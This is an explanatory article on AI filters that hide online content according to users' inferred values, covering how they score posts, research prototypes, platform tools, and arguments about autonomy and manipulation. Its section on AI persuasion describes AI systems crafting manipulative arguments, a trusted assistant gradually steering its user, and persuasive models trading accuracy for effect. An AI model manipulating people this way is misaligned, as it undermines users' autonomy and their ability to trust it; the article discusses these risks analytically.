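# AI filters that hide online content according to a user's inferred values: the case for, the case against, and the risk of manipulation

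## What a value-based content filter is and how it works

A value-based content filter is software that estimates what a person values, scores posts, videos or web pages against that estimate, and hides or demotes whatever scores low. Researchers can build such filters now because large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can read every post in a feed and rate what it expresses. Since late 2025, Instagram, Threads and Facebook have added AI controls that use much of the same technology but are based on topics rather than values. People disagree about whether a value-based filter serves its users or gradually changes them, and much of that disagreement depends on how the filter works.

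"Values" here means a person's lasting standards for what matters, such as honesty or loyalty to family. They differ from passing wishes, such as wanting a laugh tonight, and from tastes for a topic, such as a fondness for train videos. All three leave similar traces in a viewing history, which is one reason values are hard to infer correctly. "Suppression" means removing an item from what the user sees, or ranking it so low that the user is unlikely to reach it.

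### Neighbouring tools

Most large feeds already use engagement ranking, which orders content by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, reply, like or share. Like a value-based filter, an engagement ranker builds a detailed profile of its user and ranks most posts too low for the user to see, but it predicts what the person will do next and has no model of what the person thinks is good. Platforms have commercial reasons to keep engagement ranking. When Meta tried feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to figures cited in *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026).

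Platform-wide moderation removes or demotes content that breaks rules that are the same for everybody. A value-based filter can treat users differently, and people want different things even from content that few would defend. Platforms typically demote misinformation, for example, but *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which some users wanted no unreliable content, while others wanted to know what their friends and relatives were reading so that they could talk to them about it.

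With keyword muting, the user chooses a word and the app hides posts that contain it. Because the app ignores the word's meaning, somebody who mutes "diet" misses news about Japan's parliament, the National Diet, and still sees every weight-loss post that avoids the word. But keyword muting doesn't rely on an estimate of the user, so it has little that can drift or that the operator (whoever sets a filter's objective and can change its rules) could quietly manipulate.

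### The pipeline, step by step

A value-based filter starts with signals about the user. Some come from behaviour, such as likes, follows and how long a video stayed on the screen. Others are given deliberately, such as survey answers, slider settings or a typed request. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked.

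The software uses these signals to estimate the person's values. In the simplest design, the estimate is a short list of weights, one per value, with higher weights for values the person cares about more. With a questionnaire or sliders, the weights come more or less directly from the answers. With behaviour, the developer has to infer them. For instance, a model can label the values expressed in posts the person liked and posts they scrolled past, and the developer can then fit the weights that best distinguish the two groups. The estimate can also be plain text, such as a paragraph about what the person wants to see and avoid.

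Next, a language model labels each item. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a post's text, images and link descriptions, along with definitions of 19 values and two posts they had rated by hand. The model then rated the post on each value from 0 to 6. The researchers checked its ratings on 4,562 posts from X (formerly Twitter), each already labelled by at least four people. The model's ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's differed from the consensus of the others by 1.07. So the model did about as well as one more person would have, but an error of nearly a point is not small when the most common rating is zero. The model also had no information about the author, and a post about law and order may express different values coming from a police chief than from a defence lawyer.

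The software then combines the estimate and the labels into a single score for each item. It can hide every item below a threshold, sort the feed by score, or do both. Using a threshold leaves a definite list of removed items, which a designer could choose to show, but sorting leaves no such list because it only moves low-scoring items further down the feed.

In the last step, the filter updates its estimate of the user's values when the user likes or skips a post, complains, or edits a setting. Users can object to an unwelcome post they see, but not to the loss of a post they never saw. Unless the designers show users samples of what the filter hid, most corrections will be requests to hide more.

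### One post, two users

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe the scoring step in full. They took their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who theorises that people in different cultures recognise the same basic values but prioritise them differently. The current version has 19 values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and opposite values tend to conflict.

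| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (one's public image) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility | Openness to change |
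| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

Every post gets 19 labels, *v*₁ to *v*₁₉, each a whole number from 0 (the post does not support the value) to 6 (it expresses the value strongly). Every user has 19 weights, *w*₁ to *w*₁₉, each between −1 (show me less of this) and 1 (show me more). The score is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying each label by the matching weight and adding up the results:

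score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉

The software sorts posts from the highest score to the lowest, and posts with equal scores keep the order X gave them. The weights determine how much each value counts relative to the others. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post with four points of personal security scores the same as a post with one point of tradition.

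In one of the labeled posts that the researchers published, a former Amazon employee who became vice-president credits a series of managers who fought for the promotion and offers to explain how readers can get promoted too. GPT-4o rated the post 6 for achievement, 5 for self-directed actions, 4 for self-directed thoughts, 3 for dominance, 2 each for stimulation, face and humility, 1 for hedonism, and 0 for the other eleven values.

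The researchers describe two users, Jeanne and Jeff. Jeanne wants to see caring, dependability and universal concern, so she gives each a weight of 1, and she gives −1 to achievement, dominance and resources. Jeff does the reverse. Both leave every other value at 0. The post scores 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 for Jeff and −9 for Jeanne, which ranks it below posts that express no values in her feed, since those score 0.

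Few people have preferences that simple, and in the researchers' example Jeanne would also like to hear about her colleagues' accomplishments. Suppose she raises the weight on achievement to 0.5 and weakens the penalties on dominance and resources to −0.25. The same post now scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and ranks above the neutral ones. Jeanne wanted news of her colleagues, but her new weights also let in the Amazon vice-president, because they apply to the values in a post regardless of who is speaking.

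A user who raised the weights on only the two self-direction values would also give this post a 9 (5 + 4), so people with quite different priorities can see the same post for different reasons. A label of 0 can mean either that a post has nothing to do with a value or that it attacks that value. If a user sets tolerance to 1 and changes nothing else, tolerant posts will rise, but a tirade against foreigners and a photograph of lunch will probably both score 0 and appear in X's own order. To push the tirade down, the user would have to give a negative weight to some other value that it does express.

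A sorting rule hides posts by ranking them too low to be shown. In one of their experiments, the researchers drew a pool of roughly 270 posts from each person's X feed and displayed the 20 with the highest scores. The other 250 or so, 93% of the pool, never appeared, although no rule banned them. Jeanne misses the vice-president only because 20 other posts scored higher. Participants in the experiment could usually tell the value-ranked feed from X's own.

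The comparison feed, in X's order, also stopped at 20 posts, so ranking by values hid different posts than ranking by engagement did, but no more of them. A real feed continues well past 20 posts, and what readers miss depends on when they stop scrolling. All 270 posts had already passed through X's engagement ranking before the researchers scored them, so the value-ranked feed was drawn from posts X expected to hold that user's attention.

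### Where the values come from, and who runs the filter

The formula works the same way whatever the source of the weights, but what the weights mean depends heavily on the source. Weights inferred from behaviour require no effort from the user and stay up to date, but they mix values with habits, moods and idle curiosity. A questionnaire is designed to measure values directly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the Portrait Value Questionnaire, a standard 57-item survey that measures how a person prioritises the 19 Schwartz values. Even a perfect measure of someone's values can differ from what they want in a feed. One participant in the study's interviews valued the preservation of nature but still turned that slider down because, in their experience, people on Twitter "amplify the worst part of it".

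Sliders let the user close that gap by hand. The researchers offered 19 of them, each with a definition beside it and adjustable in steps of 0.25. A plain-language request can include conditions that sliders can't, such as wanting to see the values of societal security and caring only in political posts, but a language model has to interpret the request, and the user has to trust the interpretation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest, as future work, an interview in which the software asks follow-up questions before it settles on an estimate.

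El Malki and colleagues call a feed intentional when it follows goals that people state, and emergent when a system infers what people want from their use of the app. A feed of either kind can be generic, with one rule for all users, or personalised. TikTok's "For You" feed is emergent and personalised. Twitter's old chronological feed was intentional and generic, because users chose whom to follow and everyone saw the newest posts first. A value-based filter is personalised by definition. It is intentional if users state its weights, and emergent if the system infers them from behaviour.

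Who runs the filter affects what it can do and whom the user must trust. A platform can draw on all its posts and apply value scores when it first gathers candidates for a feed, where they have the most effect. But it also sets the objective, and it earns its money from attention. A third party, such as the maker of a browser extension, has no such stake in how long people scroll, but it can usually only rearrange the posts the platform supplies, as happened with the 270 posts. Open networks loosen that limit. Bluesky, a social network on an open protocol, lets outside developers collect posts and serve their own feeds inside the app. The filter could also run on the user's own device, so the profile of the user's values need never leave it. The user would then have to trust fewer parties, but would still have to trust whoever wrote the software and trained the model.

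### Bonsai and Puffin

Two research systems filter content using users' stated preferences throughout. Both accept requests about content in general, which may or may not reflect a user's values.

Bonsai, which El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, lets users describe a feed in ordinary words. A language model turns the description into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. Bonsai then fetches up to 100 recent posts from each source and checks for new ones every 30 minutes. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the written preferences. Posts the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, those the user wants to see less often get 1 or 2, and those that match a "never show" instruction get 0. Bonsai removes posts that score 0 from the feed.

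The system then orders the remaining posts by combining their rankings for relevance, recency and popularity. A post earns points for its place in each ranking, and a preset that the user picks decides how much each ranking counts. The user's own clicks and viewing time don't affect the order, but other people's reactions do, because popularity is the number of likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies.

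Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. All but one were academics, so the study is a poor guide to the general public. Seven annotators compared 420 posts with the users' written prompts. They rated 70% relevant or better and 16% not relevant, and judged that Bonsai should have excluded another 7%. This is decent for a prototype, but the annotators checked only posts that got through, so the results don't show how many good posts Bonsai filtered out by scoring them zero.

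*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes Puffin, a tool that YouTube creators can use to filter comments on their videos, rather than feeds. A creator writes a rough description, then labels a few comments that Puffin picks because the language model classifies them inconsistently. The resulting filter has an overall description, lists of what counts and what doesn't, and four examples, all in readable text. To make the results more consistent, Puffin runs each batch of five comments through the model five times in shuffled order and uses the majority classification for each comment.

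When a creator spots mistakes, the software groups them into patterns and proposes specific edits to the filter's text, and the creator chooses among them. Creators can also look through their comments filter by filter, which partly corrects the lopsided feedback described above because they can still find misfiled comments. Ten creators, with audiences from under 500 subscribers to over a million, used Puffin for three weeks. After the study, six were still using it or wanted to.

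### What the platforms have released

Instagram's Your Algorithm is the most developed of the commercial tools. It shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations, and they can ask for more or less of each topic or add new ones. Instagram announced it for Reels, the app's short videos, in December 2025 (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). It extended the tool to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June.

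Instagram infers the initial list from the user's activity in the app, as Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* explains, and the user can then edit it. These edits adjust a recommender that otherwise learns from taps, viewing and shares. Users can make only a narrow range of requests. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* noted that they can't ask for fewer ads, and Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, found that the control would not give her more posts from the accounts she followed.

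Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a looser version that starts from a request. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what they want more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same adjustment. Engagement still affects the feed. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that if people engage with a lot of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how much weight a request has against other signals.

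Facebook got its own version of Your Algorithm in October 2026. Users can manage a list of topics and explain in their own words what they liked or disliked about a particular post. Meta says that a language model reads the request, and the ranking system combines it with interests inferred from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. Kumari (2026) writes in *Tired of AI slop?* that the controls influence the recommendations, while Facebook's ranking systems still determine what people see.

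Other companies have similar tools. In late 2025 YouTube began testing a custom feed that viewers steer by typing a prompt. Its recommendations otherwise draw on their viewing history. TikTok's smart keyword filters, from the same year, block a word the user chooses, along with synonyms and related terms. TikTok's usual engagement-driven ranking still orders whatever the filter lets through. X, by contrast, uses AI mainly to infer what users want. The ranking code it published in January 2026 centres on a model derived from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The model predicts from a user's history which posts they will like, reply to or share.

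None of these tools scores content against the values in Schwartz's circle. Meta's *User Control*, its list of settings, describes Your Algorithm and Dear Algo as ways to enter preferences for "interest topics", but posts on the same topic can express opposing values. A post that pleads for refugees and a post that mocks them are both about immigration. Asking for more or less immigration content therefore affects both kinds of post, and when a user asks for more, engagement signals determine the mix.

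Meta has made one substantial change since October. In November it only published an explainer on Your Algorithm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*), but in December Instagram began to let American teenagers opt out of recommendations and see only the accounts they follow, newest first. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) traces the option to the $18 billion settlement that Meta reached in August with a coalition of state attorneys general, who had accused it of failing to protect teenagers. In El Malki and colleagues' terms, the option is a return to the intentional, generic feed. It isn't a value-based filter, because it uses only the list of accounts the user chose and estimates nothing else about them. Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* reports that adults can't set this feed as their default,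 although many have long asked for that.

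## The case for: filters that serve the user

People wanted software to read for them long before anyone could build it. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a program that would go through every newspaper, newswire and broadcast and make up a paper for a single reader. He called this paper the Daily Me. Developers in that decade instead built collaborative filtering, which recommends whatever people with similar tastes have liked. It works from records of who liked each item, without any account of what makes an item good. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces modern recommenders back to this method.

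Gobo, which Media Lab researchers released in 2017, gave users more control over filtering. It gathered posts from a user's Facebook and Twitter feeds in one place, offered sliders for qualities such as rudeness and seriousness, and showed which posts it had hidden and why. But each slider needed its own classifier, so users could filter only by qualities the researchers had chosen. Language models removed that limit. DiscomfortFilter, for example, turns a complaint in ordinary words into filtering rules that the user can edit. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes it as pioneering.

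The people who build and defend such filters rely on four arguments, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

### There is no neutral feed

A large platform has far more posts than any user could read, so something has to choose among them. The usual method, engagement ranking, is "far from value-neutral", according to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. Posts that excite, surprise or provoke people get more clicks, so a feed built on clicks favours enjoyment and novelty over values such as well-being or camaraderie. If every feed favours some values, someone who turns on a value-based filter is replacing the platform's standard with their own, not giving up an undistorted view. In the researchers' experiments, the two standards produced very different feeds.

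Stray and colleagues add that a recommender has to optimise something, so a company that gives up on engagement must specify another goal. Rules against bad content don't provide one, because a news recommender that never shows a false story still has to choose among the true ones.

A simpler alternative is a feed of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often, but users understand it completely and it needs no model of their character. Supporters of AI filters can reply that it works better for someone who follows forty accounts than for someone who follows two thousand, and that it never shows good posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. People spent less time on Meta's feeds when it tried making them closer to chronological, but that doesn't help either side much, because people may leave a feed sooner if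 it bores them or if it has stopped hooking them.

This argument also doesn't fit most of the software. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) notes that most tools for controlling feeds only restrict what the platform would have served anyway. Their users get the platform's slant as well as the filter's. To replace the platform's standard, a filter has to gather its own candidate posts, as Bonsai does. This is at least practical on open networks, where tens of thousands of custom feeds are now available, some with tens of thousands of users.

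The argument refutes the complaint that a value-based filter spoils an otherwise fair feed, but it does not settle whether an estimate of someone's values is a better standard than their follow list.

### Refusing to read is not censorship

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the moral case in *Moderation Is Different From Censorship*. He defines moderation as the normal business of making sure that customers like using a product, which can include keeping harassment away from customers who don't want it. Censorship is when a third party blocks a message that one person wants to send and another wants to receive. Alexander thinks platforms blur the two when they remove offensive posts for everybody because some users want to avoid them.

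Alexander asks readers to imagine a platform that bans the same posts and accounts as today, but adds an opt-in setting called "see banned posts". Banned users could still talk to one another and to anyone who had turned the setting on. To show why this would matter, he applies it to China, where any user of the social network Weibo could then read accurate information about Tiananmen Square by clicking a button. He would also like users to be able to set separate filters for harassment, sexual content and conspiracy theories to different strengths, and to choose which fact-checker to trust. This is close to a value-based filter with explicit settings.

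The argument assumes that censorship is wrong because it interferes between a willing speaker and a willing listener. A filter that the listener chose doesn't interfere in that way, because the speaker can still reach everyone else. *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning* (Moses, 2024) also warns against conflating content moderation with censorship, though its aim is to defend moderation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to a practical problem with deciding centrally. They cite research in which members of minority groups said that platforms mistook their posts for hate speech when they recounted racist language used against them. Readers who wanted to see those posts had no say in the decision.

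Alexander concedes that some arguments for true censorship have value. False ideas can spread among people who are eager to hear them, bomb-making instructions hardly count as ideas, and extremists who find one another can organise. A personal filter solves none of these problems, because the readers want the content. A platform that offered one could perhaps drop its rules on rudeness, but it would still need rules on terrorism.

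The distinction is harder to apply when software guesses what the reader wants. A person who leaves Alexander's setting off knows that it exists and roughly what it hides, but someone whose values the software inferred may have refused nothing in particular. They could even be the willing listener in his definition of censorship and never find out that there was a message. Under open censorship, they would at least know there was something to look for. In *Moderation Methods vs Censorship Claims*, Jameson Lopp similarly argues that when users of a Bitcoin forum don't know they need to repost their content elsewhere, the forum has in effect suppressed it.

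Supporters can answer by borrowing Alexander's setting, in which the filter keeps everything it hides and the user can look through it at any time. A filter that only sorts posts could instead show samples from the bottom of its ranking. So the moral argument works well for a filter that people know about and can switch off, but much less well for one that runs unannounced.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) raises a different complaint, that even user-controlled tools suppress entire items. It proposes transforming lawful but distressing content for each reader instead. A reader might then get the news in an angry post without the abuse. But they would be reading words the speaker never wrote, so they would have to trust the software more than if it had just removed the post.

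### Attention is scarce and posts are cheap

Every's *Noise-Canceling Filters for the Internet are Coming* (2023), an early statement of the attention argument, opens in a busy café, where the writer hears only music thanks to noise-cancelling headphones. Twitter is harder to tune out. For each interesting tweet, the writer sees roughly three vapid threads, two reposted TikToks and maybe one semi-funny meme. Too much of this leads to "viral malaise", the writer's term for a numb and slightly sad feeling. The writer asks whether language models such as GPT-4 could now filter out unwanted posts the way headphones block out noise.

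People have limited time, and language models can now produce plausible posts very cheaply. Anyone who rejects posts by hand has to look at them first, which uses up the attention they were trying to save. Only a filter that screens posts before the person sees them can keep up with the volume.

Self-control doesn't solve the problem, because an engagement ranker learns from every lapse. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) describes a common failure in which people habitually engage with low-quality but "addictive" content, and the algorithm then makes it more prominent. On this view, a filter lets a person decide once, in a calm moment, instead of hundreds of times while scrolling.

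Filtering posts is harder than blocking noise with headphones, though, because nearly everyone who wears headphones in a café considers the chatter noise, while a thread that one reader finds vapid may be a useful summary to another. Even Every's writer admits that the viral posts are sometimes pretty good. An overly broad filter will hide those too, and this seems to happen in practice. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports that earlier filters built on a single text-only model suffer from "severe over-association", which means they hide posts only loosely connected to what the user objected to.

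The same paper offers a remedy, a system called MAP-V that divides the work between several models. Some describe what an item's images show. Another judges the item and is instructed to rely on those descriptions and not to speculate about what the item might be related to. MAP-V also puts star badges on items that match the user's preferences especially well, partly to ease the fear of missing out. The badges are sensible, because someone who only sees a filter remove things has little reason to believe that it can identify what they like.

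The attention argument is a convincing case for filtering, but much of what it covers has little to do with values. Email spam filters save people a great deal of attention without inferring their values, and a filter for machine-made junk could be nearly the same for everyone. Values matter when people would disagree about what counts as junk. Jeff, who wants to see achievement and resources, might enjoy a well-made video of somebody's luxury holiday, while Jeanne, who doesn't, might consider it clutter.

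### Why supporters want filters to infer

Settings also take attention, which people are reluctant to give them. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the open problems of their field, which suggests that people make little use of the existing ones. Yet *Social Media Feed Elicitation* describes users' desire for more agency over their feeds as overwhelming, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite people who tried to get rid of unwelcome posts by liking other things. People seem to want a feed that suits them more than they want to configure one.

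Even a diligent user can't list everything they would reject. Wang and colleagues explain that people typically start with a vague intuition about what they want to see or avoid and struggle to turn it into a description or rule, although they can often judge an example straight away. Some of what they would reject also doesn't exist yet. Stray and colleagues observe that people can't find all their news by searching, because they don't know about new events. For the same reason, nobody can write a rule against a controversy that starts next week.

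Values might get around this because, in theory, they carry over to new cases. According to Schwartz, a person's general priorities help predict behaviour as varied as voting and cooperating with others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite a catalogue of more than two hundred thousand values, rights and duties, far more than anyone could set by hand. They use 19 broad values instead, because they consider most of the specific ones special cases of these. If a filter had its user's priorities among those 19 right, it could judge a post on a subject the user had never thought about.

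*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to upsetting content. Its system infers a "sensitivity profile" for each person and filters by that profile instead of applying a platform's single definition of harm to everyone. According to the paper, this places "the locus of control on the user rather than the platform".

An inferred profile describes the user, but the user doesn't necessarily control it. If the software builds the profile from clicks, it also captures the habits that supporters of these filters criticise engagement ranking for relying on. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* proposes a control that depends on "conscious preferences and values, rather than habitual behavior". Users type instructions, such as a request for more posts about a foreign aid programme, and the system logs them. Users can later edit any instruction, or press "up" or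 "down" beside it if the algorithm has under- or overreacted. But people tend to avoid the kind of work needed to keep the log in order.

A reasonable compromise is for the software to make the guess and the user to correct it, much as YouTube creators do with Puffin. How much this protects people depends on whether they can tell what their corrections do. Stray and colleagues cite one study that found placebo controls can raise users' satisfaction, and another that found users can miss even large effects of working controls. So users' reports that a filter represents them well aren't strong evidence that it does.

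Stray and colleagues also describe a case in which an inference conflicts with a request. Suppose software can infer that someone has an eating disorder, research shows that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people, and the person asks for dieting videos. There are decent reasons for the software to refuse. But a supporter of filters who thinks it should refuse is no longer defending the user's own choice, which most of the other arguments for filters depend on.

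### Protection against persuasive AI

The fourth argument concerns persuasion by AI, a danger that supporters expect to grow. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and AI safety, has written about it for years. He imagined a system into which anyone could enter a conclusion and a target audience, and which would return the most convincing arguments for that audience. Taking part in any discussion would then put a person's values at risk.

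Another writer in the same debate, Benquo, suggested that most people may already live in such a world. If they can't tell a sound argument from a trap, it makes sense for them to ignore arguments and go by whether the speaker seems friendly. On this view, a trusted filter would let people take arguments seriously again, as well as keeping things out.

The argument depends on three premises: that AI will get better at changing people's minds in ways they wouldn't endorse, that people can't reliably detect this unaided, and that software working for the reader can. *Risks from AI persuasion*, by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, lists such software as a possible defence. Developers would build systems that distinguish manipulative content from useful information, and individuals would use them to filter what they read.

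Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Companion Piece* describes a study of AI persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring messages to the individual added only 0.4 percentage points to their effect on average. The models were most persuasive when they flooded a conversation with checkable claims, each of which added about 0.3 points, and the techniques that increased persuasion most also made the models less accurate. Mowshowitz guesses that personalisation is still at an early stage. But if these results hold, much of the defence against AI persuasion would consist of checking facts, which a filter could do without information about its user's values.

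Fact-checking wouldn't stop the attack that worries Wei Dai most. When the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that persuasion tools would probably improve gradually and that defences would improve too, Wei Dai asked which defences he meant. Wei Dai himself could think of only two in the long run. One was to solve metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, so that AI could filter out arguments that are merely persuasive. The other was to retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and block everyone else. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run, but he expected other hurdles sooner. He also hoped for help from AI debate, in which systems argue opposite sides of a question, and from technologies nobody had thought of yet.

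Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave Wei Dai a more hopeful answer. He imagines automated systems that read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intends. In his view, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. The attacker chooses a message by predicting that it will move the reader for reasons the reader wouldn't endorse, and an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. Filtering would be only part of the defence, and senders might also have to accept legal liability or put down a deposit, so that every failed attack would cost them something.

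Wei Dai's hard case is a long and apparently normal conversation about ethics. Christiano imagined an attacker who, at each point, thinks of several things a sincere person might say and sends the one that pushes the reader furthest towards the attacker's chosen view, so no single message needs to look odd. Christiano argued that the defender would eventually notice that the errors kept leading in the same direction. But good arguments also lead in one direction, and the defender never sees the alternatives the attacker rejected. Christiano accepted that this could make manipulation hard to tell from sound reasoning, though only where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the reader and their AI don't. That is a large exception, since people learn most of what they know from others.

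Wei Dai also sketched a filter and identified its flaw. The filter would predict what an uncorrupted friend might say and treat anything far outside that range as a sign of tampering. But a friend who had honestly changed their mind in an unexpected direction would look corrupted too. Their own AI might warn them that voicing the new view could get them blocked, and moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought.

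A trusted filter could also start to persuade its user. Barnes describes a user who finds an assistant reliable on everyday matters they can check, comes to trust it on matters they can't, lets it summarise the news, and ends up locked in to that product. She also expects people who fear manipulation to have more reason to limit themselves and their children to content that fits their ideology. Miessler (2023), in *Our Personal AI Assistants Will Soon be Our Interfaces to the World*, welcomes personal AIs as "filter layers between ourselves and reality" but concedes that controlling somebody's AI will largely mean controlling them.

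Supporters can reply that having no filter would be worse in a world full of capable persuaders, and that people could at least choose a filter that doesn't come from the platform. Christiano compares the problem to cybersecurity, and thinks it may be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it doesn't seem especially hard in principle. The comparison suits messages that lie or threaten, because people benefit from security software even when it is imperfect. It is less reassuring for a filter that protects values, because antivirus software doesn't have to distinguish between its owner being tricked and learning something.

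## The case against: filters that shape the user

Critics argue that a value-based filter, even one built with good intentions, affects what users believe, want and eventually value by selecting what they see, and that users may not notice. Philosophers usually describe this harm as a loss of autonomy, where autonomy means governing one's choices by reasons and values one can recognise as one's own. Most of their work concerns engagement ranking and targeted advertising, so applying it to value-based filters takes some extrapolation.

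An invented case helps to compare their accounts. Nora, whose mother lives in a nursing home, scrolls quickly past news stories about neglect in nursing homes and often closes the app soon afterwards. A filter infers that these stories distress her and stops showing them, without telling her. Its developers sell no advertising and only want their users to be less miserable. Nora feels better, but she also asks fewer questions when she visits her mother.

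### What autonomy requires

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) divides theories of autonomy into two families. Internalist theories require people to act from motives they identify with, while externalist theories require them to respond to reasons that also make sense from the outside. Internalists and externalists can disagree about Nora. If she would, on reflection, endorse her wish not to think about neglect, an internalist can say that the filter helps her live by her own motives. An externalist will point out that a story about neglect gives her a reason to check on her mother, and that she can't respond to that reason if the filter hides the story.

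Internalists about autonomy struggle with people whose motives come from pressure, such as a wife who willingly puts her husband's wishes first because she was raised to. Similarly, if a filter has selected Nora's news for ten years, it may have helped produce her approval of it. Externalists struggle to explain, without being arbitrary, which influences destroy autonomy and which are just part of anyone's history.

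Bonicalzi and her co-authors also distinguish the capacity for self-government from the right to be treated as someone who has it. A website full of misleading advertisements violates that right even if experienced users never fall for them. If Nora's sister tells her about the neglect stories anyway, the filter has little effect on what Nora knows, but its developers have still decided for her what she can cope with. A critic can object to that decision without any evidence of harm.

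### Hidden influence and the dispute over intent

The best-known charge against online influence is manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines this as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they are normally open.

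Nora's filter is covert, but it is less clear that it exploits a weakness. Susser and his co-authors draw a similar line between nudges, which are ways of presenting options to influence people's choices. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it is visible and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. Nora's filter also hides its influence, but it shields her from her distress and doesn't use that distress to sell her anything, so it fits only part of the definition.

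Their explanation of why manipulation is harmful fits her better. They argue that it harms the process of deciding, so it can harm a person even when the outcome is good. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. The person would be happy but might also be confused and suspicious, because they wouldn't know what had changed them. Nora may likewise notice that she worries less and not know why. Susser and his co-authors accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could justify this harm.

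Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks manipulation is the wrong charge, because standard accounts of it require intent. In Graff's example, Alice feels left out after scrolling through photographs of her friends at parties. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing about this, invites her to a concert, and she accepts in a mood that makes it hard to think clearly. Nobody would say that Brandon manipulated her, which is a good reason to require intent. If her feed instead shows her an advertisement for the concert at that moment, because its algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements in that mood, this seems worse, but it is hard to identify anyone who intended it. Each employee may honestly say that they didn't foresee the effect. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its public statements are poor evidence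 of them. It is even more controversial whether algorithms have intentions.

Graff considers a definition by Pepp and colleagues that doesn't mention intent. On their account, something that influences a person is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The concert advertisement meets this condition because the algorithm chose it for its tendency to produce clicks. Nora's filter arguably doesn't. She now asks fewer questions, but the filter hid the stories because it predicted that they would upset her, not because hiding them tends to have this effect. So even a definition without intent may not cover a filter meant to help its user.

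Graff's proposal resembles the law of negligence more than a theory of rights, despite the paper's title. On this view, online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exercises it could refrain. Similarly, a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos has wronged them even if no one can prove that it caused a particular cancer. By this standard, there is a plausible case that the developers of Nora's filter wronged her. They could have foreseen that people often find a subject distressing because it matters to them, and they could have asked her before hiding it.

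Graff holds that an autonomous person responds to good reasons and keeps to a reasonably coherent set of commitments. If Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French, a feed that keeps drawing her to concerts can damage her autonomy even if each concert is worth attending. An influence can undermine either part of autonomy in a particular choice or weaken the underlying ability, which gives four kinds of harm. Graff's examples mostly involve feeds that show people falsehoods or temptations, but a filter could do similar damage by leaving things out, as the table shows for Nora.

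| What autonomy requires | Harm to a particular choice | Harm to the ability to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to reasons | Nora doesn't check on her mother's care because she never sees the reason to | She loses practice at judging upsetting news |
| Keeping to commitments | She resolved to watch over her mother, and the filter removes the reminders | She comes to see herself as someone who can't cope, and stops making such resolutions |

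The second row can also count in the filter's favour. Nora's scrolling would look much the same if she and her sister had agreed that the sister would monitor the home while Nora studied for an exam. In that case, the stories may be the distraction, and the filter may help Nora keep to her plan.

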